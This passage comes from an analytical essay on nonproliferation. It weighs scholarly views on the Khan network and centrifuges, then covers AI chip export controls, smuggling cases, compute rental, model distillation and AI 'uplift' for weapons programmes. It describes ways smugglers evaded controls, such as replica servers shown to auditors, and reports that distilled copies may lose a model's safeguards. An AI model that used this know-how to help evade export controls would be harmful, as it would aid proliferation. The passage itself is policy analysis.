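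Kroenig's data provide much less evidence about illicit procurement. They exclude purchases from private firms, such as Pakistan's orders in Europe and the German drawings Iraq bought. They include Khan's sales to Iran, Libya and North Korea because Kroenig considers these state policy "according to any reasonable definition of the term". That description fits the Libyan deal poorly. None of those three buyers had acquired a weapon by 2000.

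Industrial capacity, not foreign help, had the largest effect in the study. Countries that made their own steel and had more than 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity were about 31 times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons in a given year as similar countries that did not. Kroenig treats industry and assistance as separate advantages in his model and does not test whether assistance worked better in countries that had the industry to use it, as one would expect from the idea of absorptive capacity.

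### Hymans on mismanaged programmes

Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, found that later nuclear weapons programmes succeeded less often and took longer than earlier ones. He counted 17 projects in which a government had clearly committed itself to building a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded when he wrote, and they had taken about 17 years. If technology and suppliers mattered most, the later programmes should have been faster, because they had more published science and a black market to draw on.

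Chance is unlikely to explain why the ten successes include all seven of the earliest projects. The probability of that would be about 0.6% if success were unrelated to starting date. The failures were not simply due to a lack of money either, since average income per head at the start was higher in the countries that failed ($5,520) than in those that succeeded ($3,773).

Hymans blames management. Most of the early projects were in countries whose institutions kept politicians out of technical decisions, so scientists could organise their own work. Most of the later ones were in states where a ruler could overrule anyone, and the more such a ruler wanted the bomb, the more he interfered. Mao's China is an apparent exception, since it tested a bomb in 1964, three years ahead of schedule. Hymans replies that the project's head, Nie Rongzhen, protected his experts from Mao's politics, and that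 the Cultural Revolution would probably have wrecked the project if it had still been unfinished in 1966.

He argues that foreign help can make a well-run project move much faster, but that a badly run one may lose ground by relying on it. In 1948 Argentina's president, Juan Perón, gave an Austrian physicist, Ronald Richter, a secret island laboratory to work on controlled fusion. Four years later Richter said he had succeeded, but he had misread his own experiment. By then Perón had lost the support of Argentina's physicists, one of whom said he would serve only in Richter's firing squad. Perón had no one qualified to judge Richter whose advice he would take, and hiring Richter damaged the expertise Argentina already had.

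Training scientists abroad can also harm the state that arranges it. Carrigan credits such training with building South Africa's nuclear programme, but in Yugoslavia it contributed to the programme's loss of staff. Many young Yugoslavs studied at Western nuclear laboratories in the 1950s, while Tito was seeking a bomb. Thousands of the country's scientists and engineers later emigrated, including several of the programme's key people. The physicist Ivan Supek stayed and campaigned against nuclear weapons.

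The main problem with Hymans's argument is that suppliers became more careful in the same years, which could also explain the slowdown. He answers that the slowdown began in the 1970s, while export bans and inspections were weak until the early 1990s. That is mostly right, although France cancelled Pakistan's reprocessing plant in 1978 and the United States was pressing other suppliers by the end of that year.

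Outside force also ended some of the programmes that Hymans counts as failures. War stopped Iraq's programme, which Braut-Hegghammer thinks would otherwise probably have produced a weapon by the mid-1990s. Hymans objects that it makes little sense to imagine the programme without the war, because the ruler who mismanaged the scientists also chose to invade Kuwait. This is a good reason to expect states with such rulers to fail, but it doesn't show that Iraq's engineers could not have finished a weapon.

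### Kemp's simpler machine

Kemp (2014) questioned whether buyers needed suppliers. For *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, he studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with formerly secret American and British government studies. He concluded that nearly all states could make a basic centrifuge of the kind developed in the 1960s without foreign help or any material that export controls could withhold.

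Kemp and his colleagues also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said that the technical barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s because ordinary industry improved while the machine stayed the same. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, stressed another of Kemp's findings, that 13 of the 20 states had managed without outside help and several of the others could have done so.

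Kemp estimated that Pakistan took six years to complete the more demanding design Khan had stolen, while simpler, home-grown machines took an average of two. If the comparison is fair, using the stolen design delayed Pakistan by four years.

The comparison may be unfair because it depends on what counts as complete. Pakistan enriched its first trace of uranium 28 months after Khan came home, which is close to the two-year average. The six years evidently run to a later point. If the home-grown programmes were timed only to a working prototype, much of the gap disappears.

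The countries that developed centrifuges independently also differ from the buyers. They include Sweden and Italy, where an engineer could get good parts from a local workshop. But according to Nextgov, Kemp found that 14 countries had succeeded with only a minimum of people and equipment, which he thought many or most developing countries could now match. However, a small team in an industrial country also relies on skills outside the laboratory, which its staff numbers don't include. Building a prototype is also much easier than building a plant, as Pakistan found.

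One of the once-secret American studies supports Kemp's view of what was possible, but not his view of speed. In it, Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, judged that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant. The country would need help from others with more experience to build it faster, according to the National Security Archive, which published the report. Union Carbide was making a forecast and had no such programme to observe.

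Kemp makes an exception for states that cannot run a research programme, and names Libya and possibly Iraq. He and Hymans agree on this. Both think a state's organisation limits it more than its access to equipment does.

### Montgomery's four stages

Montgomery brought these arguments together in 2025. He divides the spread of a technology into four stages and asks what can go wrong at each.

| Stage | What happens | What held Khan's network and its customers back |
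|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | New users gain access to the technology | Incomplete, inaccurate plans for a design that Urenco had already abandoned |
| Adoption | They put it into production | A demanding machine, no access to its designers, too few engineers and factories |
| Integration | They change their existing systems to make use of it | Rivalry inside Pakistan's programme, poor oversight, slow progress towards making parts at home |
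| Stabilisation | Other states act to contain the effects | Exposure, followed by negotiations while the Iranian and Libyan programmes were still small or barely existed |

Tighter controls followed the network's exposure and made the next purchase harder. Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges was, on balance, a success for nonproliferation.

Montgomery chose the Khan network because it seemed especially likely to help its buyers, so its failure to do so would count heavily against the usual view. Israel would have been a harder test of his argument. France built facilities for Israel and trained the people who would use them, while Khan's customers got parts of uneven quality and occasional advice. Montgomery has strong evidence of what goes wrong when a state buys from a smuggler, but it doesn't refute Kroenig's argument about help from governments.

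His most original claim is that buying can leave a buyer worse off than not buying. Pakistan's engineers, for example, had been planning a simpler centrifuge, and when the programme dropped that design for Khan's, it had to change all its enrichment plans.

The earlier formula for the chance of completing a step, 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *b*), does not include this effect, because *d* is held fixed when a state buys. Suppose a state has a 0.6 chance of completing a step by itself (*d*) and a purchase has a 0.4 chance of working (*b*). If the state's engineers pursue both, the chance of completing the step rises to 0.76. If they neglect their own design and *d* drops to 0.2, the chance is 0.52, lower than if the state had bought nothing.

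A weak state has less to lose by buying. If *d* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.2, buying doubles its chance of success even if it gives up its own work entirely. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a purchase does the most damage when it displaces work that was going well.

None of Khan's customers is known to have abandoned a promising design of its own. Libya had no such design, so its purchases could waste money and attract attention but could hardly slow its engineering. Iran's team was so small at first that it might not have got far with a simpler machine either.

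Even Pakistan may not have lost time by buying. Bhutto approved a centrifuge laboratory in February 1975. At Kemp's average pace, Pakistan would have had a simple centrifuge early in 1977, about a year before it first enriched uranium. But Pakistan had less industry than many of the countries in that average. Even if buying was slower, Pakistan did enrich uranium to weapons grade with the machines it had bought and copied.

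Iraq's experience, by contrast, suggests that foreign help did speed up the work. Its centrifuge team spent a year working on an old American design on its own, and enriched uranium only after it switched to German help. A year is a short trial, and that work prepared the team for the German drawings, but the same people clearly did better with help.

### Who gets help, and from whom

Comparing buyers with states that managed alone can mislead, because the two groups differed before anyone bought anything. Montgomery himself says the states seeking help are often those least able to use it. Suppose strong states need eight years alone, weak states need 20, and help saves either kind three years. If only the weak states buy, buyers will take 17 years and the others eight, so help will seem to add nine years even though it saved three. Kemp's comparison of two years with six is open to this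 objection, and so is any argument that starts from the poor record of Khan's customers.

In Kroenig's data the bias probably runs the other way, because governments had mostly helped states that were already fairly capable and had reason to want a weapon. Before he matched the observations, recipients had the industrial capacity he thought relevant in 75% of cases, against 23% for other countries, and a long-standing rival in 76%, against 27%.

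Matching removes only measured differences, and nobody has measured how determined a government was or how good its engineers were. Kroenig also found that states are more likely to provide sensitive help to a country that shares an enemy with them, and a country with a dangerous enemy already has more reason to seek the bomb. The multiplier falls from 8.1 to 4.4 when he compares only countries with weapons programmes, so part of the larger figure may reflect which countries wanted a weapon.

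These biases help explain why Kroenig and Montgomery reached opposite conclusions. Governments tended to support capable partners and sent engineers with the equipment. Khan sold to states that had failed to get help elsewhere, and he sent them much less help.

### What a first weapon leaves out

Kroenig and Hymans both count a programme as successful when the state gets its first weapon. By that measure Khan did little for North Korea, whose first test used plutonium. But Montgomery accepts that the centrifuges have since added to its stockpile, so his overall verdict depends on whether delays to other buyers, which are hard to establish, outweigh the clear growth of North Korea's arsenal.

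Libya presents the opposite problem, because its programme ended before its largest order was complete. Hymans observes that inspectors found much of Libya's equipment still in its packing crates. That fits his account of mismanagement, but the parts that arrived in the final year could also have been in crates because the plant was still under construction.

### If a blocked buyer turns to its own engineers

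The two critiques of the usual view lead to different policies. If Kemp is right, controls cannot stop a determined state with competent engineers, so governments should try to change its motives. He suggests easing the threats that make states want nuclear weapons, and making the weapons disgraceful rather than prestigious. He would keep some controls because they still limit access to high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb.

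If Montgomery is right, a government that blocks the sale of a bad design may push the buyer towards a better one of its own. Montgomery also asks whether restricting a technology advertises its value, and whether selling it might sometimes be useful because it makes the buyer dependent, discourages the buyer's own inventors or creates openings for surveillance and sabotage.

American and British intelligence came close to such a policy when they watched Khan's network for years before closing it. The danger is that an unskilled buyer may learn, as Iran did. An agency that leaves a smuggler in business has to know what he is selling and how good his customers' engineers are. Agencies have often misjudged the engineers, as the CIA misjudged Pakistan's in 1978.

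Defenders of controls can also point out that blocking purchases is most likely to redirect a buyer to its own engineers if they can already design a centrifuge. Controls matter least for such a state because it would not have depended on smugglers for long anyway. A state like Libya cannot turn to its own engineers, so blocking its purchases leaves it with very little. Kemp concedes that controls add to the difficulties of badly organised states.

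Dennis defends delaying a programme because it gives diplomacy and economic pressure time to work. He suggests doing this by interrupting the way the programme acquires tacit knowledge. Carrigan would extend export controls to knowledge and tell the IAEA who is training where. Hymans objects that shutting out foreign students would also exclude people like Supek, who came to oppose their government's plans through contact with Western science.

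Another defence is Miller's argument that the threat of sanctions deters some states from ever starting a programme. It persuaded several of the scholars who reviewed his book for ISSF, an online forum on international security. Kemp's evidence cannot capture such deterrence, since a history of centrifuge programmes leaves out any government that decided not to begin because it expected trouble with suppliers.

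States that can already make what they need also continue to buy abroad. Decades after Pakistan mastered enrichment, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Pakistan's Growing Uranium Enrichment Program* argues for trying to thwart the country's illicit purchases. Pakistan would be unlikely to buy foreign goods if they gave it no advantage, though they may now save it money more than time.

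None of these defences addresses the transfers that mattered most in Kroenig's data. At a Carnegie Endowment event in 2010, he described states as particularly worrying suppliers, partly because they can undermine export controls. A licensing office could not have stopped France from helping Israel, because the French government wanted to help. Only pressure on that government could have stopped it.

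### Evidence that would separate the views

One test is what happens when a buyer loses its suppliers. If purchases were speeding up its programme, the programme should slow down. If they were holding it back, it should eventually recover and go faster with its own designs. If Kemp is right, a competent state should lose little.

| Buyer and cut-off | What followed |
|---|---|
| Pakistan, from 1978 | Learned to make inverters, kept buying other goods |
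| Iraq, August 1990 | Could not make the missing centrifuge parts in the five months before the bombing |
| Libya, 1992 | Made little progress, went back to Khan in 1995 |

None of the three clearly sped up, which counts against the strongest version of Montgomery's claim. The test is imperfect because Iraq had very little time and Pakistan never lost all its suppliers. A programme planned around imports will also suffer more from losing them than one that never relied on them.

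Better evidence would come from timelines that start and stop at the same points for every country, with figures for staff and spending. Researchers lack those figures for most centrifuge programmes. If they had them, they could compare buyers and non-buyers of similar ability and see whether Pakistan took three times as long as it needed to. Kemp's case would be much stronger if a state with little industry had built a whole plant, not just a prototype, without foreign parts.

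Hymans suggested in 2013 that Iran's best scientists had been reluctant to build a bomb for its rulers, and warned that an attack on the nuclear sites would rally them behind the project. Israel and the United States have since bombed those sites. If Iran now moves quickly towards a weapon despite having less equipment, that would support his view that scientists' commitment matters more than hardware. Slow progress would be harder to interpret, because the loss of Iran's main plants could also explain it. Inspectors still cannot visit the bombed sites to check how far Iran has got.

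## Smuggled chips, rented computing and copied models, 2022–2026

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the chips used to train and run advanced AI models, and of the machines used to make those chips. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips openly have bought them through smugglers or rented them in other countries, and American laboratories accuse several of these companies of training models on the outputs of American models. Unlike Libya, these companies have many engineers who can use the chips, so the chip controls work only if they prevent delivery.

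### The rules since October 2022

Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which the Californian company Nvidia designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan. The 2022 rules required a licence for chips above a performance threshold. Nvidia responded by making slower versions for China that fell just below it, and a year later the United States tightened the threshold to include them. The rules also covered chips made abroad with American technology. The United States restricted expertise as well as equipment by requiring Americans to get a licence to help a Chinese factory make advanced chips.

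Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the controls as expanding "in fits and starts". In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. Four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, one of its more powerful chips, to approved customers in China. The Wire China pointed out that prosecutors announced a case the same day against a smuggling ring, many of whose chips were H200s.

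The newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued it and runs export controls for the Commerce Department, already required a licence to send advanced chips to China, or to a company headquartered there, wherever the chips were going. It now also requires one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion unusually high. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the shipments. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls.

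The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) objects that the exemption could give American cloud companies an advantage over other data centre operators in Thailand. The exemption rests on the assumption that American ownership makes diversion unlikely, but the largest prosecution so far involves a co-founder of an American server maker.

### What prosecutors have alleged and who has admitted it

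Super Micro builds servers, the computers that hold the chips. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, along with Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and pose as the final user. The only value the department gives for goods that went on to China is at least $510 million, for a few weeks in April and May 2025. The $2.5 billion is the value of the sales to the intermediary, though press reports often describe it as the value of the diversion.

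Super Micro is not a defendant and says the three men deceived it. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that the company's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted and undermined the audits.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea does not establish that Liaw or Chang is guilty. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), and Chang is still at large.

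A week before Sun's plea, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the charges, which have not yet been tested in court. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, adds that Lui's company received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia between January and October 2024. In one alleged transaction, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer in China. This statement is unusually direct evidence of where goods ended up, but it covers less than 3% of the alleged total by value.

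Alan Hao Hsu and his company had already pleaded guilty when prosecutors announced the Houston case in December 2025. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says they "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. CyberScoop, citing the plea agreement, reports that the company sold chips worth that amount to Chinese businesses. Both accounts can be true if the buyers had ordered some chips that never left the United States.

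| Case | Goods sold or ordered | Goods that allegedly reached China | Defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | At least $160 million | Part of that, amount not given | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; two others pleaded not guilty |
| Super Micro | About $2.5 billion | At least $510 million | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang at large |
| Lui | More than $300 million | More than $300 million | Arrested and charged |
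| Keelung, Taiwan | 130 servers | 74 servers | Nine people charged |

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports the Taiwanese case and also counts 14 defendants in five American cases. The American cases have produced guilty pleas and judgments, but a court excluded key evidence in one. In Tampa, prosecutors say the supposed buyer of the chips was a property company that had never completed a property deal. In a Los Angeles case, shipments left with apparently valid papers for Malaysia or Singapore, and exports to those countries did not then need a licence. The November rule closes that gap, but as with the earlier nuclear controls, the government acted after buyers had exploited it.

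Prosecutors have an easier task here than in the Khan cases, where suppliers could claim an innocent use for centrifuge parts. With AI servers, the dispute is about where they were going and whether the seller knew, not what they are for.

### From dollars to computing power

Prosecutions cover only the smuggling that investigators found. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That range is wide enough to be consistent with either a minor leak or a major source of supply. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had entered China illegally in three months.

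The alleged Lui order was for 27 servers at a total of $7.6 million, or about $281,000 each. At that price, the $510 million in the Super Micro case would have bought about 1,800 servers. Servers of this type usually hold eight GPUs, which would make about 14,500 chips.

But the Super Micro indictment also covers the B200, a newer and more expensive chip. If a server with eight B200s costs $450,000, the same total spending buys only 9,100 chips. If each has the computing power of 2.3 H100s (an older Nvidia model often used as a unit of measurement), they equal about 21,000 H100s.

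Calculating a share also requires knowing China's total computing power, and public estimates of that are poor. The table therefore uses two round assumptions, 1 million and 3 million H100s.

| | $510 million | $2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent number of H100s | 14,500 to 21,000 | 71,000 to 102,000 |
| Share if China has 1 million | 1.4% to 2.1% | 7% to 10% |
| Share if China has 3 million | 0.5% to 0.7% | 2.4% to 3.4% |

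The second column shows why the difference between sales and arrivals matters. This one network supplied a noticeable part of China's computing power if everything the intermediary bought went there, but very little if only the $510 million did.

Measuring a shipment as a share of the national total can also understate its importance. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported training its December 2024 model, V3, on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had made for China. The smaller shipment would contain about seven times as many chips, which could greatly expand what a single laboratory could do if it received them all.

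At about $35,000 each, the 140,000 chips in Grunewald and Fist's central estimate would have cost about $5 billion. The three American cases in the first table total about $3 billion over more than one year, assuming every server reached China. If the central estimate is right, most of the trade in 2024 has not led to a public prosecution.

### Checking where the chips are

Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does with their products unless they know it intends to divert them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that a seller who sees warning signs must ask questions and may not deliberately avoid the answers. But many small resellers operate around the world, and the bureau that would have to trace their sales has a small budget and outdated technology.

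One assessment rates ten ways of checking on chips after export. Checks on shipping documents score low because smugglers forge them. Visits to the data centre score high but take a lot of labour, so they suit only the riskiest exports.

The Super Micro case shows that visits can also fail to detect diversion. In August 2025 the company's auditors recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises. Prosecutors say the real servers had gone to China and the auditors had seen non-working replicas. Some of the replicas were allegedly used again that December for a Commerce Department inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works and verify who is showing them around.

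They also think highly of a method that needs no visit. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge, and the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 kilometres of the server. If a server in Singapore gets such a reply, the chip cannot be in China. A slow reply is less informative, because either distance or ordinary network delays could cause it.

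A replica could not have answered such a challenge. The method reveals little about shipping and storage, however, because a genuine chip cannot answer while it is still in its crate. In the Super Micro case, the servers allegedly disappeared at that stage. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest using the signals for continuous monitoring and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department six months from enactment to require location checks on controlled chips, and would oblige exporters to report chips that turned up in the wrong place. Nvidia has argued that building remote controls into chips would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. The hacking objection applies more to a remote off switch than to a location check that only times a chip's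 reply, and by the end of 2025 Nvidia had developed optional software for locating chips. The concern about trust is stronger, because Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in a chip it was lawfully selling there, and buyers who fear surveillance have another reason to choose a Chinese product.

More ambitious proposals would have chips record how much work they do. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, examined 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones an international treaty would need most are the least developed. A reliable way to count a chip's calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then, the few companies that would have to build it into their chips may no longer dominate production. Ansari argues that such hardware does not have to be tamper-proof as long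 as tampering leaves evidence, which is roughly the standard the IAEA applies.

### Computing rented abroad

A company in Beijing can use chips in Malaysia without importing them, because it only needs to bring home the results. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives, which held the data for training an AI model in a Malaysian data centre.

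Export rules mostly concern goods that cross borders, so renting computing power had long been the most open way around the shortage. The November rule restricts it. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other places under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies to a data centre that takes on such customers after buying its chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals are open to dispute.

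Several kinds of rental remain lawful. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt, because the Bureau of Industry and Security does not consider them the same sort of threat. Data centres that already had large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue serving them. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

The new rule also requires no licence for rentals below 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Data centres that operate together count as one.

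Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or about two months on 2,048 chips. It would take five months on 760 chips of similar speed, so one Chinese customer using the whole allowance at a data centre could still train a model of that size, though the leading models of 2026 need far more computing power.

Rentals are easier to police than smuggled chips. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it. Ansari cites research in which software identified AI training from such records with 95% accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work. Cloud companies can also cut off a customer at any time. The customer depends on its supplier, as the buyers of Urenco's "black box" centrifuges do, but keeps the trained model after the rental ends.

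### Copies of models

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, stronger one. The copier sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to respond the same way. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Doing it to a competitor's model usually breaks the terms of service.

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models on a large scale. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for more than 13 million exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models, and Google described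 a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini model. All three American companies compete with the ones they accuse, and Anthropic also campaigns for export controls. They could see the requests arriving at their servers, but not how much those requests improved the copiers' models.

Sixteen million exchanges provide only a small part of what is needed to make a model. If each contained 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, the total would be 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 460 times as many. Distillation can teach a model useful skills, such as how to work through a hard problem, but the copier must already have a capable model, chips and engineers. The companies that Anthropic named have this absorptive capacity.

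A copy made this way lacks the original's weights (the billions of numbers that store what a model has learned), its training data and the methods its makers used. It tends to be weaker on subjects the copier did not ask about, and it falls behind when the original's owner releases a better model. Anthropic warned that a copy may lose the original's safeguards against dangerous uses.

Someone who stole the weights would have the whole model, ready to run on suitable chips, but would still not know how to make the next version. The Khan network's electronic files, by contrast, held designs that a buyer still had to turn into machines.

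The AI Diffusion Rule would have put the weights of some advanced models on the export control list, but according to Morrison Foerster, the November rule removed that category. The removal makes little difference to theft, because thieves would ignore a licensing requirement, and laboratories have to rely on their own security and the criminal law. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Like Khan at FDO, he had copied his employer's technical documents. The documents described Google's AI chips and the systems that run them, so a recipient would have needed a chip industry to make full use of the information.

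### Why a smuggled chip is worth more than a smuggled centrifuge

Libya needed about 40 months to test a centrifuge that had arrived fully assembled. The chance that a Libyan purchase would complete a step (*b* in the earlier formula) was low even when the goods arrived. A Chinese cloud company can use a smuggled server soon after it arrives, because the company already runs thousands of similar ones, and for a Chinese AI company *b* is close to the chance of delivery.

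An incomplete delivery also matters less to a buyer of chips than to a buyer of centrifuges. Without rotors, the other parts of Libya's 10,000 centrifuges were useless, whereas a company that receives half the servers it ordered has about half the computing power it wanted. In this respect chips resemble Iraq's chemical weapons more than its nuclear programme. Seizing one shipment will not stop a buyer of chips, but controls that stop only some shipments still reduce what the buyer can do.

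| | Gas centrifuges | AI chips | Most advanced chipmaking machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use on arrival | Needs assembly, testing and a cascade | Almost immediate | Needs the maker's engineers |
| Half an order | Often worthless | Worth about half | Worthless |
| Ease of tracing | Parts look like ordinary industrial goods | Recognisable, but easily resold | Very large, and the maker knows its customers |
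| Copying at home | Took Iran and Pakistan years | Limited by access to the machines | No working copy by the end of 2025 |

### The machines that make the chips

Making the most advanced chips requires lithography machines that print tiny patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. Each weighs about 180 tonnes and depends on ASML's engineers for installation and upkeep. By the end of 2025, ASML had never sold one to a customer in China, because the Dutch government had not licensed such sales. The Netherlands and Japan also restricted some less advanced machines in 2023. The extreme ultraviolet machines meet the four tests of a chokepoint better than any other good discussed so far.

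Buyers can still try to obtain what such a machine produces. In 2024 analysts found a TSMC-made component in an AI processor from Huawei, China's leading chip designer. TSMC was not allowed to make such components for Huawei, but a different Chinese company had placed the order. Since then, American rules have required chip factories to presume that an advanced design is for a restricted AI chip unless there is good evidence otherwise. The November rule leaves designers in China and other restricted countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

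China is also trying to build its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype earlier that year, with help from former ASML engineers and parts from older machines. The prototype produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Iraq's centrifuge team relied on a similar mix of foreign specialists and imported parts, but China has far more engineers and money, and an embargo is unlikely to end its work. The hardest part may be making the machine reliable enough to run all day in a chip factory, just as Pakistan's hardest work came after its prototype.

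### Do the controls slow China or help its chip industry?

Some of the best evidence that the controls hurt comes from the people they target. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Smugglers and their customers also take risks that they would have little reason to take if companies had an adequate domestic supply. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He was defending his own policy, but if he was right, Huawei's output was of the same order as Grunewald and Fist's estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024.

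In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50% in four years and the controls had spurred Chinese competitors. Nvidia wants to sell to China, so he is not neutral either. But later in 2025 the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips that Washington had approved for sale, which suggests that it was willing to give up some computing power to build its own industry. American officials have also argued for selling. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that Chinese developers should come to depend on American technology. Montgomery raised the same possibility about weapons technology.

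The two sides are partly talking about different controls. Withholding chips gives Chinese manufacturers customers they would otherwise have lost to Nvidia, while withholding chipmaking machines limits how many good chips those manufacturers can make. The United States would do the most to create a competitor if it withheld the chips but allowed sales of the machines. With both controls in place, China has a strong incentive to make its own chips but a limited ability to do so, at least until it has a lithography machine that works in a factory. It is unclear how much the controls added to that incentive, because China was spending heavily on its chip industry well before 2022.

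Epoch AI, an American research group, found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap varying between four and 14 months. This gap does not measure the effect of the controls, because nobody knows how large it would have been without them, and distillation may have narrowed it. The comparison also covers only publicly released models, and it does not show how many users a laboratory can serve or how many experiments it can run. A laboratory with fewer chips can sometimes match a competitor's best model within months and still lag in both.

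## AI models in place of the hired expert, 2023–2026

A smuggled chip is useful to a Chinese AI company because the company already has engineers. Weapons programmes without enough engineers have had to do without or hire them, as Iraq hired its German specialists. Since about 2023 they have also been able to ask an AI model. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much access to a model improves a person's performance. They have measured it mostly in biology, so any conclusion about centrifuges rests on analogy.

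### A sect with the wrong specialist

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, had money, equipment and some trained chemists. It released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 20 people and making thousands ill. It also tried for years to make biological weapons but failed. For the report *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, interviewed the sect's former leaders to find out why.

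The chemical programme partly worked because the sect could buy what it needed on the open market, and because a trained chemist following a recipe is doing familiar work. Biology demanded more practice. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said at the study's launch, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, was a virologist who was not well versed in bacteria. His cultures became contaminated, and the sect's devices for spreading them failed. Iraq also relied on an expert whose knowledge didn't fully match its needs: Schaab knew carbon-fibre rotors but could tell the Iraqis little about steel ones.

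Poor management made things worse. The sect's leaders ran the weapons work themselves and exaggerated its progress to please their guru, Shoko Asahara. This account comes largely from the recollections of people involved, some of them on death row, and NTI points out that there are very few other cases to compare it with.

An adviser with the right background might have told Endo early on what was wrong with his cultures. An expert hired by a weapons programme also explains documents, chooses among designs, teaches hands-on skills and organises the work. AI models are much better at some of these jobs than at others.

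### Explaining documents

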